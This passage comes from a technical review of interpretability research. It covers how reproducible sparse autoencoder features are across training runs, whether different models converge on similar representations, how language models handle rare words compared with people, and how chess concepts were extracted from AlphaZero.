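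Larger SAEs may recover the general latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs find more of these features, starting with the most common. A general feature that disappears when an SAE splits it should therefore return in a large enough SAE. In tests on two models, about 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. For word prefixes, places and species, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at recovering both general and specific features, and some general features disappeared and then returned as SAE size increased.

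This seems to conflict with the finding that absorption increases with size, but the SAEs in the two studies are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and their theory requires a suitable number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues report absorption rates for public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so the general features might have returned at larger sizes.

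### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs reliably found a model's own features, two SAEs trained from different seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the total similarity between paired directions was as high as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular). A latent counted as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

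Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs with 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is not very strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two latents.

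Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else. One SAE can therefore miss a pattern that another finds in the same activations.

The relationship between firing rate and sharing was uneven. The most active latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the least active in only one, but between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a steadier trend on the same model, using SAEs with 16,384 latents. The table gives the average similarity between paired latents from different runs.

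| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The least active latents had few examples to learn from. The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens would have fired about 500 times. Even so, similarity varied widely in this group, and some must have matched closely.

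Song and colleagues used artificial data to show that competition for latents could also cause the trend. They created ten groups of 80 features each, with group frequencies following Zipf's law, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two. If two runs each represent only one or two of the 80 features in the rarest group, they may well represent different ones, even though all 80 are equally real.

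### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two or three training runs are too few to distinguish a latent that appears in half of runs from one that appears in nearly all of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which exactly 64 could be active on any token, and each was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

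The team took one SAE as a reference. For each of its latents, they counted the number $X_i$ of other SAEs that had any latent with a decoder direction at least 0.7 similar. The estimated chance that latent $i$ reappears in a new run is then

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

A latent counted as stable if it had counterparts in at least 95% of the other 95 runs, and as unstable if it had them in at most 5%, which is no more than four runs. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Matching the latents one to one instead gave almost the same results.

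Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The average across all latents has to be 0.39%, whatever the text is about, because 64 of the 16,384 latents are active on each token. Both groups' rates are much higher than the frequency of a rare concept. The average unstable latent fired about 1,800 times per million tokens, while the concepts at the frequency cutoff of the largest Claude SAE appear about once in 12 million tokens.

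The unstable latents also mostly responded to spelling, not to obscure things. Typical descriptions were words that contain "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium", or surnames starting with "Hart". Stable latents more often responded to phrases such as "so as to", grammatical roles, or groups of words with related meanings. Among the more accurate descriptions, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of those for stable latents. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

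To measure how much these latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of them and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents only slightly worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable latents therefore matter less on average. But the test used ordinary text and large random sets, so it could miss a few latents that matter a great deal for particular rare words. For example, GPT-2 reads an unfamiliar name in pieces, and a latent for the piece "cran" might be important for reading such a name.

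Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference. An SAE trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty, instead of a fixed number of active latents, had only 0.3% unstable latents and 81% stable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of these SAEs' latents recurred under most similarity thresholds, yet their automatic descriptions could score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

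### The same region, different axes

Unstable latents could be random directions, or they could be different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. An example with three dimensions shows how the second is possible. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three usual axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another SAE has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2).$$

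These are also perpendicular and of length one. No latent in the first SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the second, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same space, so the space is reproducible even though its axes are not. The first SAE reconstructs the point $(3,3,0)$ with strengths of 3, 3 and 0, and the second reconstructs it with 4, 1 and 1. A label for an axis in one set would be wrong for any axis in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise says that in real SAEs, the description of an unstable latent from one run need not apply to another run.

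Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Each run's unstable latents were concentrated in about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of the variation among another run's unstable latents as that run's own main directions did. A classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their directions worked almost as well on another run.

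However, 450 to 500 dimensions make up most of the space. A random 500-dimensional subspace would already contain about 65% of the squared length of an average direction. The recurring region is therefore a much looser constraint than a recurring plane would be. The team also doesn't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

A region with unstable latents can still have features of its own. The team created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar regions for them. All 20 were real and distinct, but the SAEs couldn't separate them.

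A better method can recover more of the rare features. An ordinary SAE calculates the strengths of all its latents in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced this step with a search for the best strengths for each input. They tested it on artificial data with up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with feature frequencies ranging from equal to a full Zipf distribution. Ordinary SAEs got much worse as the number of features grew and the tail got longer, but the new method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On real vision and language models, the directions it found agreed 17.6% more between runs than the average for six kinds of SAE.

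The tool therefore causes at least some of the instability. The artificial test favoured the new method, because the features had random directions instead of sharing a crowded region. By a rough calculation, even the rarest feature appeared at least several hundred times in the million training examples.

### How well firing rate predicts stability

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single training run which latents would recur in others. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds and scored each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Firing rate alone scored 0.610. Six statistics, including firing rate, together scored 0.869, and leaving firing rate out made no difference.

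For GPT-2, firing rate alone scored 0.494, no better than guessing, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in GPT-2 fired more than twice as often on average as unstable ones. Both results can be true if a few very active latents raise the stable group's average. The SAEs also differed in size, layer and training text.

The result is consistent with the trend that Song and colleagues found among the least active latents, because Lim and colleagues excluded any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. That cutoff is about 76 activations per million tokens, which is above the two lowest bands in the table. Very rarely active latents may well be unstable, even if firing rate is a poor predictor of stability among the rest.

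The best single predictor, with a score of 0.816, was how crowded a latent's surroundings are, measured by its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the team had expected. Such latents could be matched to the wrong neighbour in another run, but the matches were mostly genuine, since matched latents usually fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

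Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that are represented by many latents in every run. If so, the latents that each capture a fragment of San Francisco, which point in similar directions, may be more reproducible than an isolated latent for an obscure town. Latents for common concepts would then be more stable than latents for obscure ones, even when both fire equally rarely.

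At the very lowest firing rates, latents can recur and still be useless. In Neel Nanda's 2023 replication of the SAE that Bricken and colleagues had trained on a small model, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had almost the same encoder direction, with a similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. One input activated 95% of them at once. Nanda couldn't work out what they responded to, and removing them lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

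These latents clearly didn't represent thousands of different rare concepts, since they shared an encoder direction. When Nanda trained a second SAE from another seed, the same direction appeared again, with a similarity of 0.96. The latents' decoder directions were scattered, so a test of stability could give different results depending on whether it compares encoder or decoder weights. The cluster also seems to depend on the details of training, since only 7% of the latents in the original SAE belonged to it, and Nanda found few such latents in a later SAE for another model.

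Latents that fire on a large share of tokens are not simply accidents of training either. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of such latents from the activations and trained new SAEs, which formed far fewer of them. Many of the dense latents had identifiable functions, such as tracking position in a text or part of speech.

### What instability implies about the model

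In all of these comparisons between seeds, researchers retrained the SAE but not the language model. If the model had learned a noisy version of a rare concept, every run would have had the same noise. An unstable latent is therefore no evidence that the model's own concept is noise. Testing that would require training the language model itself from several seeds, as Fehlauer and colleagues did with Pythia. Even then, researchers couldn't simply count the latents that two models share, because two SAEs for the same model may share only 30% of their latents.

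An SAE can also make a model's representation of a rare concept look closer to that of a more common one than it is. If xenon has no latent of its own and activates only the latent for noble gases, the SAE may have lost details that the model still represents. The model's answers, or a classifier trained on the full activations, would be a better test of whether the model distinguishes xenon from other noble gases.

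Claims that models use different abstractions from people need the most care, because absorption and arbitrary axes both produce groupings that look strange. A strange latent is worth taking seriously if it recurs across seeds and SAE sizes and removing it makes the model's predictions worse. Recurrence alone isn't enough, as Nanda's cluster shows.

The stable latents in GPT-2 mostly had familiar descriptions, but this may not mean that the model's main concepts are much like ours. A language model wrote the descriptions, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared the wording of only those that predicted a latent's activity fairly well. A concept with no good description in human terms would probably have been excluded. The best place to look for one is therefore among the excluded latents, particularly any that are stable, strongly affect predictions and still have poor descriptions.

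## Comparing representations between models and with people

Two sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into different latents, which makes latents hard to compare between models. Researchers can instead compare how close together each model places different items. If two models both place helium close to neon and far from Paris, their representations of helium are similar to that extent, whatever directions they use. People can also judge which things are alike, so researchers can compare a model with a person in the same way.

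### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, so a good model of either should recover the same structure.

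To measure agreement, they give both models the same $n$ items and find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is a made-up example with six elements and two neighbours each.

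| Element | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | neon, xenon | neon, gold | 0.5 |
| Neon | helium, xenon | helium, xenon | 1 |
| Xenon | helium, neon | iron, copper | 0 |
| Iron | copper, gold | copper, gold | 1 |
| Copper | iron, gold | iron, gold | 1 |
| Gold | iron, copper | iron, copper | 1 |

The overlap is 4.5/6, or 0.75, although the models have no neighbours in common for xenon. Two unrelated models would score 0.4 on average, because each item has only five possible neighbours.

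Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on photographs of places and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks had more nearest neighbours in common. They then compared language models with image models, giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the image models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

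*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar pattern for concepts in a study of language models alone. The models had to infer concepts, including objects from the THINGS database. Those that got more than 70% right arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those below 50% differed from one another.

The theoretical case for convergence assumes plenty of data. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, certain learners end up with a similarity between $a$ and $b$ that depends only on how often the two occur together:

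$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

Two such learners would match perfectly if they learned from these exact probabilities, but real models learn from samples. If a pair co-occurs $c$ times on average in a text collection, the actual count typically varies by about $\sqrt{c}$, which is 1% of the average for a pair with 10,000 co-occurrences and 50% for a pair with four. Even if the theory is right, models trained on different samples could match closely on common things and still differ on rare ones.

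### What the similarity scores measure

The neighbours a model finds depend on what else is in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between an image model and a language model with many more candidates. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between the two models' neighbours was 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs and 0.008 among 15 million. In a small set, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

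Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop in neighbour overlap to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024. In both studies, overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

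A small set of examples is a poor test of agreement about rare concepts. The nearest neighbours of an obscure mineral among 1,024 Wikipedia captions are probably whatever rocks happen to be included. If two models share these neighbours, both represent the mineral as a rock, but their representations of it may otherwise have little in common.

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes the similarity of every pair of items in each model and measures how well the two sets of similarities match, from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide models get high CKA scores even when they have nothing in common. For independent random noise of equal strength in $d$ dimensions, the score on $n$ items is about

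$$\frac{d}{n+d},$$

which is 0.5 for 1,024 items in 1,024 dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This favours deep models, which have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's items so that captions no longer go with the right pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes

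$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.50, but 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.10. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 image-caption pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

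In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole set of items rather than just close neighbours, and it depends on numerical similarities rather than only on which items are related. They therefore used a measure that covers the whole set but compares only which items are linked. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items using the smallest total length of links, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with the models' capacity. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely.

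However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared, so the tree-based measure mostly repeats a local one. It also found that the weaker CKA trend could result from calibrating the best match over many layers. When the comparison used a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore unsettled whether models converge on a wider arrangement. Even the rise in shared neighbours may not continue. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs, the rise levelled off for recent language models.

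Untrained models can also have similar representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less alike.

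The CKA figures alone are weak evidence for this, because pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.84 on 800 items. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592, compared with 0.435 for trained models), and chance overlap was below 1%, so width can't explain the whole result. One possible reason is that prompts with the same words or format produce similar activations in any network of this type.

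Two models can have similar representations of an item without having learned anything about it. This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns how similarity changes as trained models improve. Usama and Chang also found greater similarity on problems that most models failed (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. High similarity on rare concepts would therefore be weak evidence of learning unless it exceeded the similarity between untrained models.

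Even when models' representations agree because of learning, the agreement doesn't show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs normally trigger a certain state in a brain, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. We can't determine from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or something broader. Similarly, two models that give xenon the same neighbours might both represent xenon, or both represent only "some noble gas". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to look at how a model uses the representation, for example in its answers.

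### What an average can hide

The studies in this dispute mainly used photographs, captions and reasoning problems, and their headline scores average over all items. Wikipedia captions must include some very obscure subjects, but the scores don't separate these from common ones.

Suppose a test has 950 common items and 50 rare ones, and two models share 60% of their neighbours on the common items. If they share 50% on the rare items, the average overlap is 59.5%. If they share none on the rare items, it is 57%. Losing all overlap on the rare items lowers the average by only 2.5 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the other differences between models.

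An average can even rise while agreement on rare items collapses. If a newer pair of models shares 65% of neighbours on the common items and none on the rare ones, the average is

$$0.95\times 0.65 + 0.05\times 0 = 0.6175,$$

which is higher than the 0.595 of the older pair. A graph of average scores would show convergence.

How researchers choose the items matters just as much. In the Zipf example with a million items and a billion mentions, 93% of items have fewer than 1,000 mentions each, and together they account for about 18% of all mentions. If two models share 60% of neighbours on the more common items and 10% on the rarer ones, their average score is about 0.51 when items are drawn in proportion to mentions, but about 0.14 when every item is equally likely to be drawn. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real image-text collections, where more than two-thirds of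 their concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies. A random sample of captions would therefore contain few examples of most concepts.

### Agreement by word frequency

One study does measure how agreement changes with frequency. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a model's representation of an item as

$$\mathbf{r} = A(\mathbf{z}\odot\mathbf{m}) + \boldsymbol{\eta}.$$

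The list $\mathbf{z}$, which is the same for every model, has a 1 for each attribute the item has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Each model has its own strengths $\mathbf{m}$ for these attributes and its own directions $A$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ by the matching strength. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, is error, partly from limited training data. If this account is right, models should agree less about words that appear less often in their training data.

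Bangachev and colleagues tested this on common English words, using the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between language models and text embedding models. Overlap was higher for more frequent words and followed a roughly straight line when plotted against one over the square root of frequency $f$:

$$\text{overlap} \approx a - \frac{b}{\sqrt{f}}.$$

The error of an average also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so they interpret the result as noise from limited data. With made-up values, if noise lowers the overlap by 0.02 for one word, it lowers it by 0.2 for a word 100 times rarer. If the overlap without noise, $a$, is 0.5, the predicted overlap reaches zero for a word 625 times rarer than the first, so the pattern must change somewhere in the tail.

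The decline is evidence for noise over the other two accounts, because different models could still agree about less common words if they replaced them with more common relatives or grouped them in a stable way of their own. The decline also matches Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that training runs with different seeds ended up further apart on infrequent tokens. However, frequent words differ from less frequent ones in other ways, including grammar and how many tokens they take up. The test also covers only common words, and no study seems to have measured agreement between models this way for concepts with only a few hundred mentions.

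An older result may conflict with this. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which Alessandro Lenci and others compared several generations of language models. It reports that the models apparently agreed less about very frequent words than about medium- and low-frequency ones. Many very frequent words have several meanings, which different models may weigh differently, so the relationship between frequency and agreement may vary across the vocabulary.

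Image generators provide more indirect evidence. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an SAE to compare natural images with those from four generators. The differences tended to be larger for concepts that were rare in the natural images, especially those the generators produced too rarely. The paper compares images rather than models' representations. It also treats each SAE latent as a concept, which is least reliable for latents that are rarely active.

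Researchers can also search for features that one model has and another lacks. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, which is like an SAE trained on two models at once, and reserved some of its latents for each model. They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen latent changed the model's answers on politically sensitive topics. These features probably reflect differences in the companies' training data and methods, so they don't show that models differ more on rare concepts.

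A crosscoder is also likely to miss rare concepts that only one model has learned. A shared latent can reduce the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one, so an exclusive concept has to appear about twice as often to reduce the total error as much, other things being equal. In tests on artificial data, crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, even when some latents were reserved for exclusive concepts. The crosscoder for the real models had about 131,000 latents, so by the cutoff that Templeton and colleagues found, it would also miss most concepts that appear less than once in 131,000 tokens.

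### Rare words with familiar parts

People can find a word familiar even if they have hardly ever seen it. "Precancellation" is very rare, but most English speakers know "cancel" and the prefix and suffix attached to it. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-J treats such words the same way.

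The study used existing ratings in which people scored their familiarity with 19,320 English words from one to seven. It kept the 2,835 words that appear fewer than 10,000 times in The Pile, GPT-J's training text (at most about once per 50 million words). Of these, 1,005 could be broken down into a simpler word plus one or more prefixes or suffixes, and 1,830 could not. The study measured GPT-J's familiarity with each word by the log probability the model gave it after neutral prompts.

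People rated the words with recognisable parts as clearly more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower scores. Across all 19,320 words, frequency explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's scores and 37% in people's ratings.

Noise can't easily explain this gap. If GPT-J had learned each rare word badly, its scores would be too high for some words and too low for others. Averaging over 1,005 words shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 32, so people's preference for words with familiar parts should still be visible in the average. Instead, the difference was in the opposite direction, at 4.9 times its standard error. The words appeared about 4,000 times each on average, so GPT-J had plenty of examples of most of them.

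But the gap may come from the measure rather than from how GPT-J represents the words. Language models are trained to give each word a probability that matches how often it occurs, so a perfect model would also give "precancellation" a low probability, however well it represented the word. Hofmann and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that these probabilities correlate with people's reading times. Even so, a low probability doesn't show that GPT-J fails to recognise a word's parts.

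A second experiment avoids most of this problem by using a choice between two nouns formed from the same invented adjective, such as "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" from "pepulative". Hofmann and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-J and GPT-4 with those of 22 native speakers, and with those of simple models that generalise from known words in different ways.

For the made-up adjective "pepulative", a model that counts different words favours the noun ending "-ity", because 88 adjectives ending in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". A model that counts every occurrence is influenced more by single common words. "Manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in The Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so this model favours "-ness", which GPT-J also chose. Across "-ive" and "-ous", the two adjective endings where English varies most, a model that counts every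 occurrence best predicted GPT-J's choices, while a model that counts different words best predicted people's.

People and GPT-J generalise in systematically different ways here, but GPT-J is hardly using a concept alien to people. It relies on a common word related to the unfamiliar one, and the same kind of bias towards frequent items also makes models give common answers to rare questions. People draw on related words too, but they seem to give less weight to how often each one occurs.

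The gap may not close as models improve. For the invented "-ive" adjectives, GPT-J matched most people's choice 63% of the time and GPT-4 only 44%. For the "-ous" adjectives, the figures were 50% and 40%. But with only 50 adjectives of each kind, a model choosing at random would usually score between about 36% and 64%, so these scores give little evidence that GPT-4 leans the opposite way from people.

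### Small word sets and disagreement among people

Comparisons of whole arrangements often use few words, because people can't judge thousands of pairs. Iaia and colleagues used 40 German nouns. They showed people three at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and counted the other two as similar. Even 40 words produce 9,880 sets of three, which they divided among 40 people.

The resulting similarities correlated at 0.53 with those from word2vec but only 0.14 with those from a German GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure comes from the input embeddings, so it probably understates what the model represents. Removing information about whether a word is concrete or abstract lowered the agreement by about 21% on average, while removing frequency information made little difference for most models.

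This result is weak evidence about rare words. Iaia and colleagues chose only eight of the 40 nouns for being infrequent, and a word that is infrequent by their standard can still be familiar to every participant. Only 28 of the 780 possible pairs, or 3.6%, consist of two of these eight words, so a model could arrange them completely differently from people relative to each other and still have nearly the same overall correlation.

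The design also doesn't measure how much people disagree, because each set of three went to only one person. If someone chose "body" as the odd one out from "body", "face" and "figure", we can't tell whether anyone else would have chosen it too. Hofmann and colleagues mention earlier studies that found people vary considerably in how they form complex words, including how much they prefer "-ity" to "-ness". Their own participants all had at least a college degree, so they may not represent English speakers in general.

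Disagreement among people limits how well any model can score. If 65% of people choose the majority answer on a typical question, a randomly chosen person matches the majority only 65% of the time. GPT-J's 63% on the "-ive" adjectives would then be close to an ordinary person's score. If 95% of people agreed, the same 63% would be far below it.

A useful measure of divergence subtracts the agreement between a model and a person from the agreement between two people. Suppose two people share 80% of their nearest neighbours for a common concept, and a model shares 75% with a typical person. For a rare concept, the figures might be 50% and 45%. The model's agreement with people is 30 points lower for the rare concept, but the gap is five points in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from people disagreeing more with one another.

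None of these comparisons measures human agreement separately for rare and common concepts. Agreement could well be lower for rare ones, since people also have few examples to learn from and may have encountered them in different contexts. Most people know little about xenon beyond its name, while a chemist may have a detailed concept of it. A model whose concept resembled the chemist's would look unusual compared with the average of everyone's answers, so for rare concepts it is best to compare models with people who know the subject well. Such people are easy to identify in chess, which is one reason the chess program AlphaZero is a good test case.

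## A test case: chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Chess is a good place to look for abstractions that people don't share, because experts have written down their concepts for centuries and a game's result shows whether an idea works. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how the game will end. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

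### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. They tested 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks, and the parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position. For each concept, they trained a separate linear model on each layer's activations to predict the concept's value, and repeated this for versions of the network saved throughout training. They also made predictions from the raw board position and the untrained network to see what training had added.

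Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The team also estimated how much each type of piece contributes to the network's forecast of the result. After 128,000 steps, the values were close to those that beginners learn from books, such as nine pawns for a queen. A network can therefore learn human concepts without human examples, probably because those concepts help it win.

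Other preferences depended on chance. In the version published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues compared how networks from four training runs handled the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the alternative 89–93%. A strong preference in one network can therefore result from its random seed, at least when the choice makes little difference to the result.

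This method can find only concepts that someone has listed. Most of the patterns the team found in later layers by other means remained unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. AlphaZero may have replaced it with a better measure of its own, but a search for human concepts can't identify the replacement.

### Extracting concepts from the search

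Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for chess concepts without starting from a list of them. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final network and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves. The final network was 75 points stronger on chess's Elo scale, enough to score about 61% against the earlier version. The different preferences therefore reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

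For each position, the search provides the continuation that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered worse. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ its activations after $t$ moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues look for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high:

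$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t .$$

The term $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $\mathbf{v}$, and minimising it favours directions with few nonzero entries. As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so the calculation presumably also requires some minimum difference between the two continuations' scores. Suppose that difference is 1, and the activations are $(3,1)$ in the chosen continuation and $(1,2)$ in the worse one. The direction $(0.5, 0)$ gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which meets the requirement with a norm of 0.5. Using only the second entry would take $(0,-1)$, which has a norm of 1. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the team reverses the inequality.

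Such a direction may fit only the position it came from, or it may represent a concept every club player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first stage keeps only concepts that another network can learn. For each candidate, the team finds other positions, called prototypes, that satisfy the same inequalities. The student network is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. It trains on some of them by imitating the final network's move probabilities, and the team tests it on the rest. In the examples the team reports, students improved much more after training on a concept's prototypes than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

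The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The team ran positions from both through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild $\mathbf{v}$ from $k$ directions of each kind. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_k$ is the closest match,

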